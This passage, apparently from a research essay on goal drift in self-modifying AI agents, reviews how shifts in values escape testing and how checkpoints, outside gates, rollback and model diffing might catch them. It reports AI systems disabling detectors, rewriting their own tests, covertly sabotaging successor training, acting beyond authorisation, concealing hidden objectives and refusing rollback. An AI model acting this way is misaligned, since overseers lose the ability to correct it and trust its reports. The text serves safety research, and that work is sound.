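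The user trial probably made the error more likely, because a model that has learned to please people will do well in a test of whether people are pleased. Suppose users would prefer the new version 70% of the time if it had become sycophantic and 50% of the time if it had not. Each vote for the new version then raises the odds that it is sycophantic by a factor of 1.4, yet also counts in favor of releasing it. This can happen without the model knowing about the trial. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly got a perfect score, but it did so by disabling the detector. OpenAI's users reported their reactions correctly, and the mistake was to treat those reactions as a measure of whether the model was good for them.

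OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately before combining them. As with the rules in the Self-Healing Harness, the separate tests did not show the combined effect.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In a more recent case, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had improved on "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* explains as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard.

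GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking. It also tried to use external tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further.

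These accounts all rely on the same newspaper report and contain no test scores, so the size of the change is unclear. However, they describe a release check working as intended. Tests of whether the model finished difficult tasks might well have supported releasing it, but tests of honesty and obedience to limits counted against it, and OpenAI based its decision on the second set.

The improvement and the fault may have had the same cause. A model that persists when a task gets hard stops less often to ask for permission. Jain described the decision as a trade-off, and Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. If so, some shifts in a self-modifying agent's values would come with the upgrade itself, and removing them might also remove part of the gain.

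OpenAI had learned from experience to look for this kind of fault. In the summer, hundreds of its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The company had also promised to add sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o rollback.

### Whether any of the models' goals changed

We would expect an agent with the final goal of making paperclips to pursue it in any format. A preference for wolves that disappears when the system prompt is removed, and malice that depends on whether the answer has to be a Python string, both seem unlike final goals in this sense.

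Wang and colleagues attribute the misconduct to characters the model had already learned to imitate, rather than to a new goal. A language model learns many kinds of character from its training text, including villains. Villains are more likely than other characters to write bad code or advice, so fine-tuning on either makes the model imitate villains more, including their other habits. Wang's team found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to such characters, and could raise or lower the rate of misconduct by adjusting them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four open models. They induced misconduct in up to 62% of answers from well-behaved models, and traced the patterns to web pages with stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

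Subliminal learning experiments leave a similar doubt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that because the teachers usually have a preference for the animal being tested, the results can't show whether the student has acquired that preference or only the concept of the animal. A student that had acquired only the concept of wolves, without a preference for them, might also mention them more often.

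Repair experiments offer evidence about how deep the change goes. Wang and colleagues reduced misconduct in GPT-4o to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, which would be surprisingly few to overturn a settled goal. But they measured the result with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of harmless conversation. These models passed the standard test but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code. The two results don't contradict each other, since the repair data differed, but they show that passing a test after a repair should be treated with as much suspicion as passing one after an upgrade.

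The distinction between playing a villain and becoming one may not matter much for the safety of a particular decision, because an agent running a factory can do as much damage either way. It matters more for premise 4, which is about final goals, and for the prediction that an agent will defend its new goal against correction. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

These experiments also give little evidence of how often a self-modification would change an agent's values. Thirteen datasets chosen because they cause emergent misalignment can't provide a base rate, and SE-Agent and related systems are too few to provide one.

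### What is left of "every" test

Known examples can't confirm the claim that goal drift may pass every test, because somebody had to detect each shift for it to become known. The claim is false for these cases, because tests of values revealed most of the shifts and people noticed GPT-4o's by watching the model in use. Some of the tests were as simple as asking a model about its favourite animal.

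The evidence fits a weaker claim much better: tests of competence often miss a shift in values, and a short, fixed test of values can miss it too. The difference matters a lot in practice for an agent that changes itself, because the right test can catch some shifts. An existing safety test could have caught the change in SE-Agent, and a test for a fault that OpenAI's staff had already been discussing could have caught the one in GPT-4o. The shifts in the Python and fishing examples are harder to catch because the tester must vary both the question and its circumstances, and there are far more circumstances than anyone can try.

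These models also didn't have to deceive an acceptance test. When they were given the right test, they failed it, as a system with no stake in the result would. The experiments therefore neither support nor refute the argument that a candidate might pass on purpose. They do show that a shift in values can go undetected despite serious testing, even when the model isn't trying to hide it. OpenAI missed such a shift in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, although some of its testers had sensed that something was wrong.

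## Who judges the change, and whether it can be undone

The metal-only planner could run the factory for years before anyone found out what it valued. Even then, the old planner would return only if whoever controlled the checkpoint chose to restore it, and the metal-only planner might not do so if it had that control.

### The same checkpoint after two kinds of damage

Suppose an upgrade damages only the agent's competence. The new planner schedules the machines less well, so the agent will make 80 million paperclips over the next decade instead of 100 million. The agent still values every paperclip, so by its own standard it gains 20 million by restoring the checkpoint.

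The damaged agent still has to recognise the problem. If the same fault leads it to blame its suppliers, it may keep the new planner and change suppliers instead. But it won't try to stop someone else from finding the cause. The original could also set a rule in advance to restore the checkpoint if output stays 10% below its old level for a month. The damaged agent might think the rule had misfired, but it would still want more paperclips.

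Now suppose the upgrade leaves competence intact but narrows the goal to metal clips, and the supplier offers cheap plastic. Over the decade, the old planner would make a billion plastic clips and no metal ones, while the new planner will make 100 million metal clips. Restoring the checkpoint therefore gains 900 million clips by the old goal but loses all 100 million by the new one. The supplier's offer makes a rollback very valuable to the original agent, but it also gives the changed agent a strong reason to refuse.

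In general, an agent with goal g has a reason to restore the checkpoint if

U_g(restore) > U_g(keep),

where U_g measures the future by goal g. Damage to competence lowers the value of keeping the new version and leaves g alone. A change of goal replaces g on both sides, so the agent judges the old version by a standard that version never had. Sotala's mind that has deluded itself and no longer wants repair is in this position. Such an agent may still find the checkpoint useful. If the upgrade also spoiled its forecasts, it can copy the old forecasting network out of the checkpoint and keep its new goal.

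Some changed agents would accept a rollback anyway. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the practical means to correct a system from corrigibility, the system's own cooperation with authorised correction or shutdown. A corrigible metal-only planner would let the old planner return. But the upgrade could have damaged its corrigibility too, so this safeguard depends on that part of the agent's motivation surviving the change.

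A changed agent's refusal to be rolled back matters only if the agent can influence whether the rollback happens. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, the company controlled the servers and the model had no part in the decision.

### Three possible judges

The candidate's own judgment of the upgrade is useless for checking its goal, even though it has more information about the new planner than anyone else. A candidate that values only metal will compare its values with those same values and find that they match.

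A self-modifying AI can also be a poor judge of its own competence. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could rewrite both its program and the tests that scored it, while the researchers measured the program's real performance in a hidden evaluation. In Pong, programs from six of the seven models ended with −21, the worst possible score and slightly below random play. These programs scored between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1 on the models' own tests. This mismatch can arise without cheating if a model builds the same mistaken assumption into its program and its tests.

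Guo and colleagues then compared several gates on another game, Breakout. One accepted or rejected each change using the model's own tests. Another, called SEAL, used games that the model could neither see nor change, and the model learned only whether each change had passed. Both kept the old program and the old tests after a rejection, so the comparison separates the effect of the judge from the benefit of rollback. The table shows average final scores over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and a human 30.5.

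| Model | No gate | Gate with the model's own tests | Hidden outside gate | Outside gate that reveals its scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

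The hidden gate did at least as well as every alternative for all six models. But the runs varied widely, and for MiniMax, the hidden gate's advantage over the gate with its own tests is too small to mean much. The experiment measured only skill at games.

Guo and colleagues explain the weakness of self-judgement with an inequality that applies to goals as well. Let α be the probability that a gate rejects a good candidate and β the probability that it accepts a bad one. Then

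α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that good and bad candidates give to any one observable event. In the all-metal sandbox, a metal-only candidate behaves exactly like one with the old goal, so TV is zero. A gate that rejects only 5% of good candidates will therefore accept at least 95% of metal-only ones. An outside gate in the same sandbox would do no better. It helps only if it has evidence that the candidate's own tests lack, such as choices involving plastic.

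A frozen copy of the original is a better judge of such choices because it can apply the old goal to situations nobody wrote a test for. If the candidate turns down the cheap plastic, the frozen copy can identify what is wrong with the plan, and it has a strong reason to restore the old planner.

But after several upgrades, the agent has several earlier versions that could judge the next change. Suppose each version accepts a successor that values plastic clips up to 5% less than it does. If each version judges only the next one, 20 upgrades could reduce the value of a plastic clip to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the original. If the first version judges all 20, the value can never fall below 95% of the original. Guo and colleagues' gate also lets small losses accumulate, because it compares each candidate with the current version and tolerates a small loss. Keeping the first version as judge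 prevents this only while that version can still understand the candidates.

A gate outside the agent's reach may be a person, a company or a separate program. It protects whatever goal its tests represent, which may be the developer's rather than the agent's. It also keeps working after the agent's goal has changed, provided the agent can't reach it. Pu and colleagues recommend putting final approval, control over permissions and the power to restore earlier versions where a candidate can't modify them. They infer this from cases of tampering, such as when the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers meant to detect its fault, and say the arrangement itself still needs testing.

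An agent with no developer would have to build such a gate itself. It could give a locked program control of the checkpoint and let the frozen copy choose the tests. The lock would keep a changed successor from interfering, but would also prevent a well-meaning one from correcting a mistake in the program.

### A weaker judge and a stronger candidate

If the upgrade works, the candidate plans better than the frozen copy that has to approve it. The frozen copy can still count the paperclips at the end of a simulated year. But suppose the candidate wants to sell a third of the machines in March because it expects demand to collapse in the autumn. If the sandbox doesn't model demand, the frozen copy has to rely on the candidate's explanation. A metal-only candidate could argue just as persuasively for selling the factory's only plastic-moulding machine.

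Pu and colleagues review several attempts to supervise stronger systems. In one line of research, models trained by weaker supervisors outperformed those supervisors. This is encouraging for training, but it doesn't show that a weaker supervisor could catch a model that was hiding something.

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses a harmful change 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. A hundred copies of the frozen original would do little better than one copy, because they all have the same blind spots.

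Even judges with different blind spots may depend on evidence that the candidate controls. AI agents that do research can run the experiments, score them and write the report, so reviewers assess the agent's own account. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which some exploits got past a separate panel of judges. In another study, RSI Control Arena, agents covertly sabotaged the training of a successor model. Some attacks succeeded without reducing performance on the assigned task, so testing that task would not have revealed them. Monitors that could read the agent's reasoning caught more sabotage but still missed some.

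Explaining a rejection can make the next review harder. Pu and colleagues describe research agents that explicitly aimed to evade review and adapted to the reviewers' detailed feedback without any change to their weights. The Breakout results suggest a similar problem even when nobody asks the agent to evade the gate. Revealing the gate's scores never improved the average result, and for GPT-5.5 it removed most of the gain. Returning only "accept" or "reject" reveals less, but it also gives an honest candidate less help in fixing its faults.

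The agent could upgrade gradually, from a one-week planner to a two-week planner and so on, so that each judge is only slightly weaker than the candidate. But small losses of value add up over a long chain of upgrades. The agent therefore has to trade off how well the judge understands the candidate against whether the judge still has the original goal.

### Changes to the judge itself

So far the gate has stayed fixed while the planner changed. Pu and colleagues use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that also revise the mechanism behind later changes, which can include the rules for accepting them. When a system revises that mechanism, evidence that the old one preserved the agent's goal or safety limits no longer applies to the new one.

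For the paperclip agent, two changes that look harmless on their own can combine badly:

1. The agent replaces the gate's hand count of paperclips with the camera's count, because the camera is faster. The old planner gets the same score either way.
2. The agent proposes the planner that maximises the camera's count. The old gate would have rejected it, but the new gate gives it an excellent score.

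Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which an evaluator and an agent's skills changed together. When the researchers removed the evaluation's fixed reference points, almost every case eventually passed a measure of report quality, even as a separate score for the agent's skills improved.

Pu and colleagues suggest checking a revised evaluator by using the old and new evaluators on the same frozen versions of the system, along with a protected reference that neither can change. The result depends on which versions are used. If the paperclip agent tested both counts only on its past planners, the counts would agree, because none of those planners tried to fool the camera. The agent would have to include a planner built to fool the camera. It could also keep the hand count in the gate permanently and treat any disagreement with the camera as a reason to reject a change.

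Changing the improvement mechanism can be worthwhile, but few studies have measured the benefit cleanly. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 114 studies, 26 of which are labeled recursive self-improvement and claim to improve an improvement procedure. Only four of those 26 compared the earlier and later versions with the same starting point and equal budgets.

### Fresh copies of one saved mind

An agent's values might also change through experience, without any upgrade. Shulman proposed a way to prevent this in uploaded human minds, which he called emulations. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, which its owners could learn by putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and by observing the software directly. Copies put to work would normally have different experiences, and their values might diverge. In Shulman's scheme,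 each copy agrees to be deleted after a limited time, and a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces it.

He thought this could produce billions of workers with the same stable values, enough to staff an army, a civil service and a police force. He used the term "superorganisms" for groups whose members would accept deletion for a shared aim. Such a group could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, depending on the values in the saved state.

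Replacement stops drift from accumulating. Suppose a month of work has a 0.1% chance of changing an emulation's values. An emulation that works continuously for ten years has about an 11% chance of changing, and the change then lasts as long as it runs. If a fresh copy takes over every month, there is still about an 11% chance that at least one copy will change, but each change ends within a month. This assumes that somebody enforces the replacement, because a copy that agreed to be deleted may withdraw its consent if its values change.

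The scheme does not check whether an upgrade is sound. An upgrade creates a new saved state, and if that state contains the metal-only error, every fresh copy will have the error from the start. Frequent replacement preserves whichever goal the saved state contains, right or wrong. The new state therefore needs its own tests, and these will have the usual limits.

Learning raises a similar problem. Shulman suggested saving a new snapshot after an emulation had learned what a job required, but that snapshot would also include any changes the experience had made to its values. Owners who never save a new snapshot avoid this risk but lose what each copy learned.

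In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that relying on brief copies of a single version could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may have no easy way to merge what they learned, and the version with the best average performance may be worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also doubted that a large mind's values are easy to separate from the rest of it, and thought finding and removing differences in values might take a lot of resources. If he is right, an agent could not simply copy its old values from a checkpoint into an upgraded mind.

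Shulman saw a danger that better tests would not remove. In a competitive market, emulations would have to earn enough to pay for their hardware, and a group with a modest productivity gain could outbid the rest. Competition could therefore force the widespread adoption of an alteration that raised productivity, even if it also raised the risk of insanity or changed values. He warned that, over time, this might produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

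The paperclip agent could face the same pressure. Suppose it needs six months to test its year-ahead planner, and a rival factory installs one without testing it. If the rival's lower prices would bankrupt the agent in four months, skipping the tests may serve even its old goal better, because it couldn't make paperclips after going bankrupt. The agent could know exactly how risky the upgrade was and still adopt it. Shulman thought emulations might try to escape such pressures by coordinating globally, but he expected competition to keep changing their values until they succeeded.

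### When a rollback restores only part of the agent

A judge who is willing to undo a change can still fail to restore the old behaviour if the saved copy is incomplete. Tallam (2026) tested this in *Layered Mutability* with an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model. The agent had a written description of its character and a memory that persisted between conversations. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats.

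Tallam compared four conditions on five tasks, such as deciding whether to release a security patch on incomplete information. A second language model scored each answer from 1 to 7 on how strongly it showed the decisive style and on how well it matched the description in force at the time.

| Condition | Description | Accumulated memory | Decisive style | Match with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
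| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the careful description while keeping the memory left much of the decisive style in place. Tallam measures the remainder with a hysteresis ratio, the share of the original change that survives the rollback:

H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

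Someone who read only the restored description would have thought the agent was back to normal. Tallam also concludes that a rollback is less effective when it is delayed, because the agent keeps storing memories under the edited description.

The result comes from one model and five tasks, and the content of the memory makes it hard to interpret. Tallam built up the memory with messages in which a user asked for quick answers with few caveats, including one that explicitly asked the agent to remember this. An agent that later gave such answers may have been following the user's wishes. No condition combined the same messages with the careful description, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining change came from the edit.

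In April 2026, Tallam ran a pilot that collected 240 answers to ten tasks from GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. This time the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured its distance from the control answer, rather than asking a model to judge style. The hysteresis ratio averaged 0.784 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.796 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

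The distances behind these ratios are harder to interpret than the ratios themselves, which look like strong support. For GPT-4o-mini, the average distance from the control was 0.153 with the edited description alone and 0.149 after the rollback. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 0.130 to 0.145. Adding 50 unrelated items to a prompt may change a model's answers regardless of its earlier description. Tallam accepts that the pilot does not establish memory as the cause, and plans a larger study that also clears the memory.

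Clearing the memory should work in a system like this. The model's weights never changed, so restoring both the description and the empty memory gives the model exactly the input it had at the start. Any remaining difference would come from chance or from a change on the provider's side.

An agent could reverse only the change itself and keep what it has learned since. *EvoUndo* (2026) studies agents that write a recovery program for each edit to their own software. The test applies the edit and then the recovery program to a range of possible states, some hidden from the agent, and checks whether the earlier state returns. Recovery is scored separately from any gain in capability. The range of states matters because a program that works now may fail later. If an edit adds a line to the agent's instructions, "delete the last line" will reverse it today, but will remove the wrong line once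 the agent has added another.

Removing the cause of a change may not remove its effects either. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own improvement step. Poisoned benchmark tasks led it to add a permanent instruction to skip checking whether a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark. The instruction disappeared in a run whose benchmark explicitly penalised the insecure code. An agent that replaced only the poisoned tasks could have wrongly judged the damage repaired.

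### Effects outside the agent

Restoring a complete checkpoint returns the whole agent to its earlier state but doesn't undo its effects on the rest of the world. By the time the paperclip agent restores its old planner, the new one may have sold machines, signed contracts and sent instructions to other programs, and some of these effects may still be in progress. Pu and colleagues recommend testing whether stop and rollback commands also reach delegated tasks and queued actions. If they don't, wire that the new planner ordered may keep arriving at the factory after the rollback.

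Other effects are permanent or impractical to reverse. A planner with damaged competence causes them by mistake, but one with a changed goal may also cause them deliberately, because such effects can protect its goal after it has been rolled back. If the metal-only planner expected a rollback, it could sign a ten-year contract to buy only steel wire. The original would return with its old goal intact but be bound by the contract to make metal clips.

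The gate can reduce this danger by limiting what a new planner may do during a trial period. It could allow weekly wire orders, for example, but require the frozen copy's approval for any contract longer than a month or any sale of machinery. These limits would slow a good planner too. One that plans a year ahead would lose much of its advantage if it could commit to only a month at a time.

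## Checking goals directly

The agent would have less need for such limits if it could find out what the new planner values before installing it. It can't learn this from the candidate's behaviour, but it also has the candidate's code, its weights and the checkpoint it came from. A planner that behaves exactly like the old one in every test might still look different internally. Inspecting the planner's internals is the strongest reply to premise 4, and researchers have tried several ways to do it.

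### Proof before change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its makers know about the environment, and a utility function chosen by the user. Its proof searcher then works through pairs of a proof and a program until it finds a proof that installing the program would increase utility. The machine rewrites itself only after finding such a proof. Schmidhuber summarises the procedure in *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI.

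Before installing a rewrite, the machine must also prove that it isn't worth searching for a better one first. *Gödel Machines* therefore describes every rewrite as globally optimal. The machine may replace any part of itself, even the proof searcher.

This protects the old goal well, because the machine judges each rewrite by its current utility function. But the proof is about results, so the machine could still install a planner that values only metal clips. It would do so if it had proved that this planner would make more paperclips in total than the machine could expect to make by searching further. It would then have weighed the loss of plastic clips in advance rather than overlooked it.

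A proof is only as reliable as its axioms. If they define a paperclip as an object that the factory's camera registers, the agent can correctly prove that fooling the camera is useful. To approve the year-ahead planner, the agent would also need axioms about a year of deliveries, demand and wear on the machines. Nobody knows how to write those, so in practice it would have to go back to tests.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

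Even an agent with perfect axioms has trouble approving a successor that will make its own decisions. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper. They wanted a "tiling" agent, which approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Their announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains that the most straightforward way to formalise such an agent leads to a difficulty of the kind Gödel discovered, which they called the Löbian obstacle.

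Suppose the paperclip agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms, T, that the action is safe for its goal. The candidate follows the same rule with the same axioms. Because the candidate plans better, the agent can't work out in advance what it will do, so it has to reason about the candidate in general terms:

1. The candidate will take an action only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
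2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the candidate takes will be safe.

The second step looks harmless, since the agent relies on T for all its own decisions. But the agent has to prove that step from T, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb stands in the way. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove that its own proof of a statement would be reliable only if it can already prove the statement. Let φ be "selling a third of the machines in March is safe". The agent can trust the candidate's proof of φ only if it can prove φ without the candidate's help. It would have to do the same for every other action, which defeats the purpose of building a better planner. T also can't prove the second step for all statements at once. That would include the statement 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove 0 =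 1.

The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten upgrades, the successor uses T and the chain stops. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow more upgrades, but every version would still have to use weaker axioms than its predecessor.

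MIRI researchers kept working on the problem, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about smarter future versions of itself. Another line of work no longer required certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors.

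Demski and colleagues sketch some results of that kind. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They begin with an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation, and they assume that how well it does depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. Any plan that includes a self-modification is then exactly as good as a plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has no need to trust a later version, because it has already made every decision, and no realistic agent could do such a calculation.

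An agent that makes one decision at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is a probability r that its other choice is red, then red is worth 5r dollars and green is worth 10(1 − r), so it will press red whenever r is above two-thirds. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself to coordinate better. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent won't want to modify itself if no such problem can arise, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

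Their results concern whether an agent would choose to change itself, and their model assumes that every self-modification works as intended. The metal-only planner came from a rewrite that did not work as intended, so even a finished theorem of this kind would not rule out such a planner.

### Keeping the goal in its own file

The paperclip agent could store its goal in a separate file that a planner upgrade wouldn't touch. The file would contain a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns the number of paperclips. Both the old and new planners would send their predictions to this function and pick the plan with the highest number. After the upgrade, the agent would check that every bit of the file is unchanged. This check is more exact than any test of behaviour, and a candidate can't pass it by behaving well.

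But the new planner might leave the file intact and never call it, ranking plans by the camera's count instead. The agent therefore also has to check that the planner uses the file, which is practical if the planner is ordinary code. People found the Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating in much the same way, by reading what it had changed.

A language model doesn't have a file like this. Training adjusts its weights to improve its output, without setting some aside for goals and others for knowledge, and the same weights may well serve both. When Betley's team trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model's answers to questions about money and relationships changed too, which would be surprising if skills and values were stored separately. An agent that wanted to freeze its goal and retrain the rest wouldn't know which weights to freeze. It couldn't easily copy the goal into a new network either,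 because each weight's effect depends on the others. Hanson raised this doubt about Shulman's emulations, and it seems at least as serious for neural networks.

The agent could train a separate network to score outcomes and keep it fixed. This would restore something like the separate file. But the scoring network would still depend on the planner's descriptions of outcomes, and an upgrade can change what those descriptions mean.

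Suppose the goal file counts objects of type 17, which the old planner's world-model uses for all paperclips. The new planner's model has separate types for wire clips and plastic clips, so somebody has to connect the old file to the new types. Every clip in the factory's records is made of wire, so they connect type 17 to wire clips. The file hasn't changed, but its count now leaves out plastic clips.

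The agent can check the connection by showing both models the same objects. The models would agree on ten thousand clips from its own warehouse, but a single plastic clip would reveal the error. For some objects, the old model has no answer to compare. If it never represented whether a clip can hold paper, the old goal doesn't determine whether a clip too small to hold any still counts. Somebody would have to decide, and different decisions would give the agent different goals.

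### Comparing two versions from the inside

An agent that can't locate its goal may still be able to see what an upgrade has changed. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones is easy, but the result is a list of perhaps billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Researchers have had more success comparing activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. They call the comparison of two versions model diffing.

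Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, they took the activations h in a middle layer and averaged the difference

δ = h(after fine-tuning) − h(before fine-tuning).

They then read this difference in two ways. They translate it into the words it most resembles, and they exaggerate the change by adding a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answers an unrelated request. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, as in the subliminal learning experiments. When they exaggerated the change and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cosy cat coffee.

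To test whether such clues are useful, an agent based on GPT-5 used them to try to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With the clues and up to five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. The best agent without the clues managed 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. With the clues but no questions, the GPT-5 agent still reached 82%, and it recognised the love of cats. This method avoids the need to ask a model about its favourite animal, which the wolf experiments showed may produce a different answer under every system prompt.

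These models were unusually easy to interpret. All their training examples shared a subject, and Minder and colleagues think the models had learned to represent that subject whatever text they processed. Adding one piece of ordinary text for every ten training examples weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent's descriptions averaged more than 2 on the five-point scale. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

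An upgrade to year-ahead planning would probably involve varied training data, so a slight change of goal might leave a much weaker trace. But a large change elsewhere doesn't always hide a narrow one. Minder and colleagues also compared some of their models with versions from before chat training. Although the difference then included the effects of all that training, the agent could still identify the narrow subject the models had learned last.

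A newer method copes better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For each token v and text x, they compute

Δ_v(x) = logit after − logit before.

They suggest doing this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, listing the 100 tokens that rose most at each position, and finding which tokens appear on the most lists. This method found more relevant tokens than Minder's at every level of dilution, up to a mix with twice as much ordinary text as training examples.

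Comparing logits before and after a modification can reveal changes that sampling would miss. If an unlikely token's logit rises by 4.6 and the others stay the same, the token becomes about 100 times as likely, going for example from one in ten million to one in 100,000. It would still be missing from nearly every 1,000-token answer, but the rise would be clear from the logits.

The result is a list of words, though, so the agent still has to work out what they imply about the goal. If "plastic" becomes more likely, the candidate may value plastic, want to avoid it, or only have read more about it. The method also ranks tokens that become more likely, whereas the metal-only planner has stopped caring about plastic. The agent could reverse the subtraction to find tokens that become less likely, but it might then learn only that the candidate talks less about plastic.

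Other researchers look for the cause of a change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, build a shared dictionary of patterns in the activity of both versions of a model, with extra emphasis on patterns that differ. In ten test models, they found patterns responsible for the new behaviour and could reduce it by acting on them. However, differences in such a dictionary can come from the texts used in the comparison rather than from the training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes a control in which researchers first adapt the dictionary to the old model reading the new data, and then to the new model reading the old data. Only patterns that appear solely when the new model reads the new data are likely to come from the training.

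In one test, two methods of comparing models detected a change in competence but missed the change in values. Researchers had fine-tuned the language model Gemma to assume its user was a woman. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that neither method discovered this assumption. Both found that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, with occasional failures such as repetition, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. A planner upgrade is supposed to change a great deal, so the agent would face many more such differences and would have to pick out the few that concern its goal.

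It might do better if it knew what to look for. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which turn the description of a character trait into something a developer can measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method starts from a plain description of the trait and collects activations from answers that show it and answers that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

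v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait).

Developers can then monitor how strongly a model's activity points along v, or subtract some of v to suppress the trait. For GPT-4o, flattery would have been an obvious trait to monitor. The metal-only planner is a harder case, because the agent would have to think of plastic before it could find a vector for indifference to it. A vector from the original may also mean something else in a heavily retrained candidate. Minder and colleagues saw a hint of this in one small Gemma model, whose activity had shifted so much during fine-tuning that replacing almost any part of it with the original's activity disrupted the model.

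### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor can combine these tools with ordinary questions. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well this works by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking teams to find it. They gave the model 52 false beliefs about the reward models that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The model learned to act on these beliefs, and further training taught it to hide them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Kocher and colleagues report that some audits took tens of hours of researchers' time.

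Diff Mining now finds some of the same evidence in one pass. On a public copy of this model, the tokens that had risen most included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. These tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, even though the model had been trained to conceal those beliefs. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual reference text. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs, but an auditor would have had to work out that "chocolate" meant the model was putting it in recipes.

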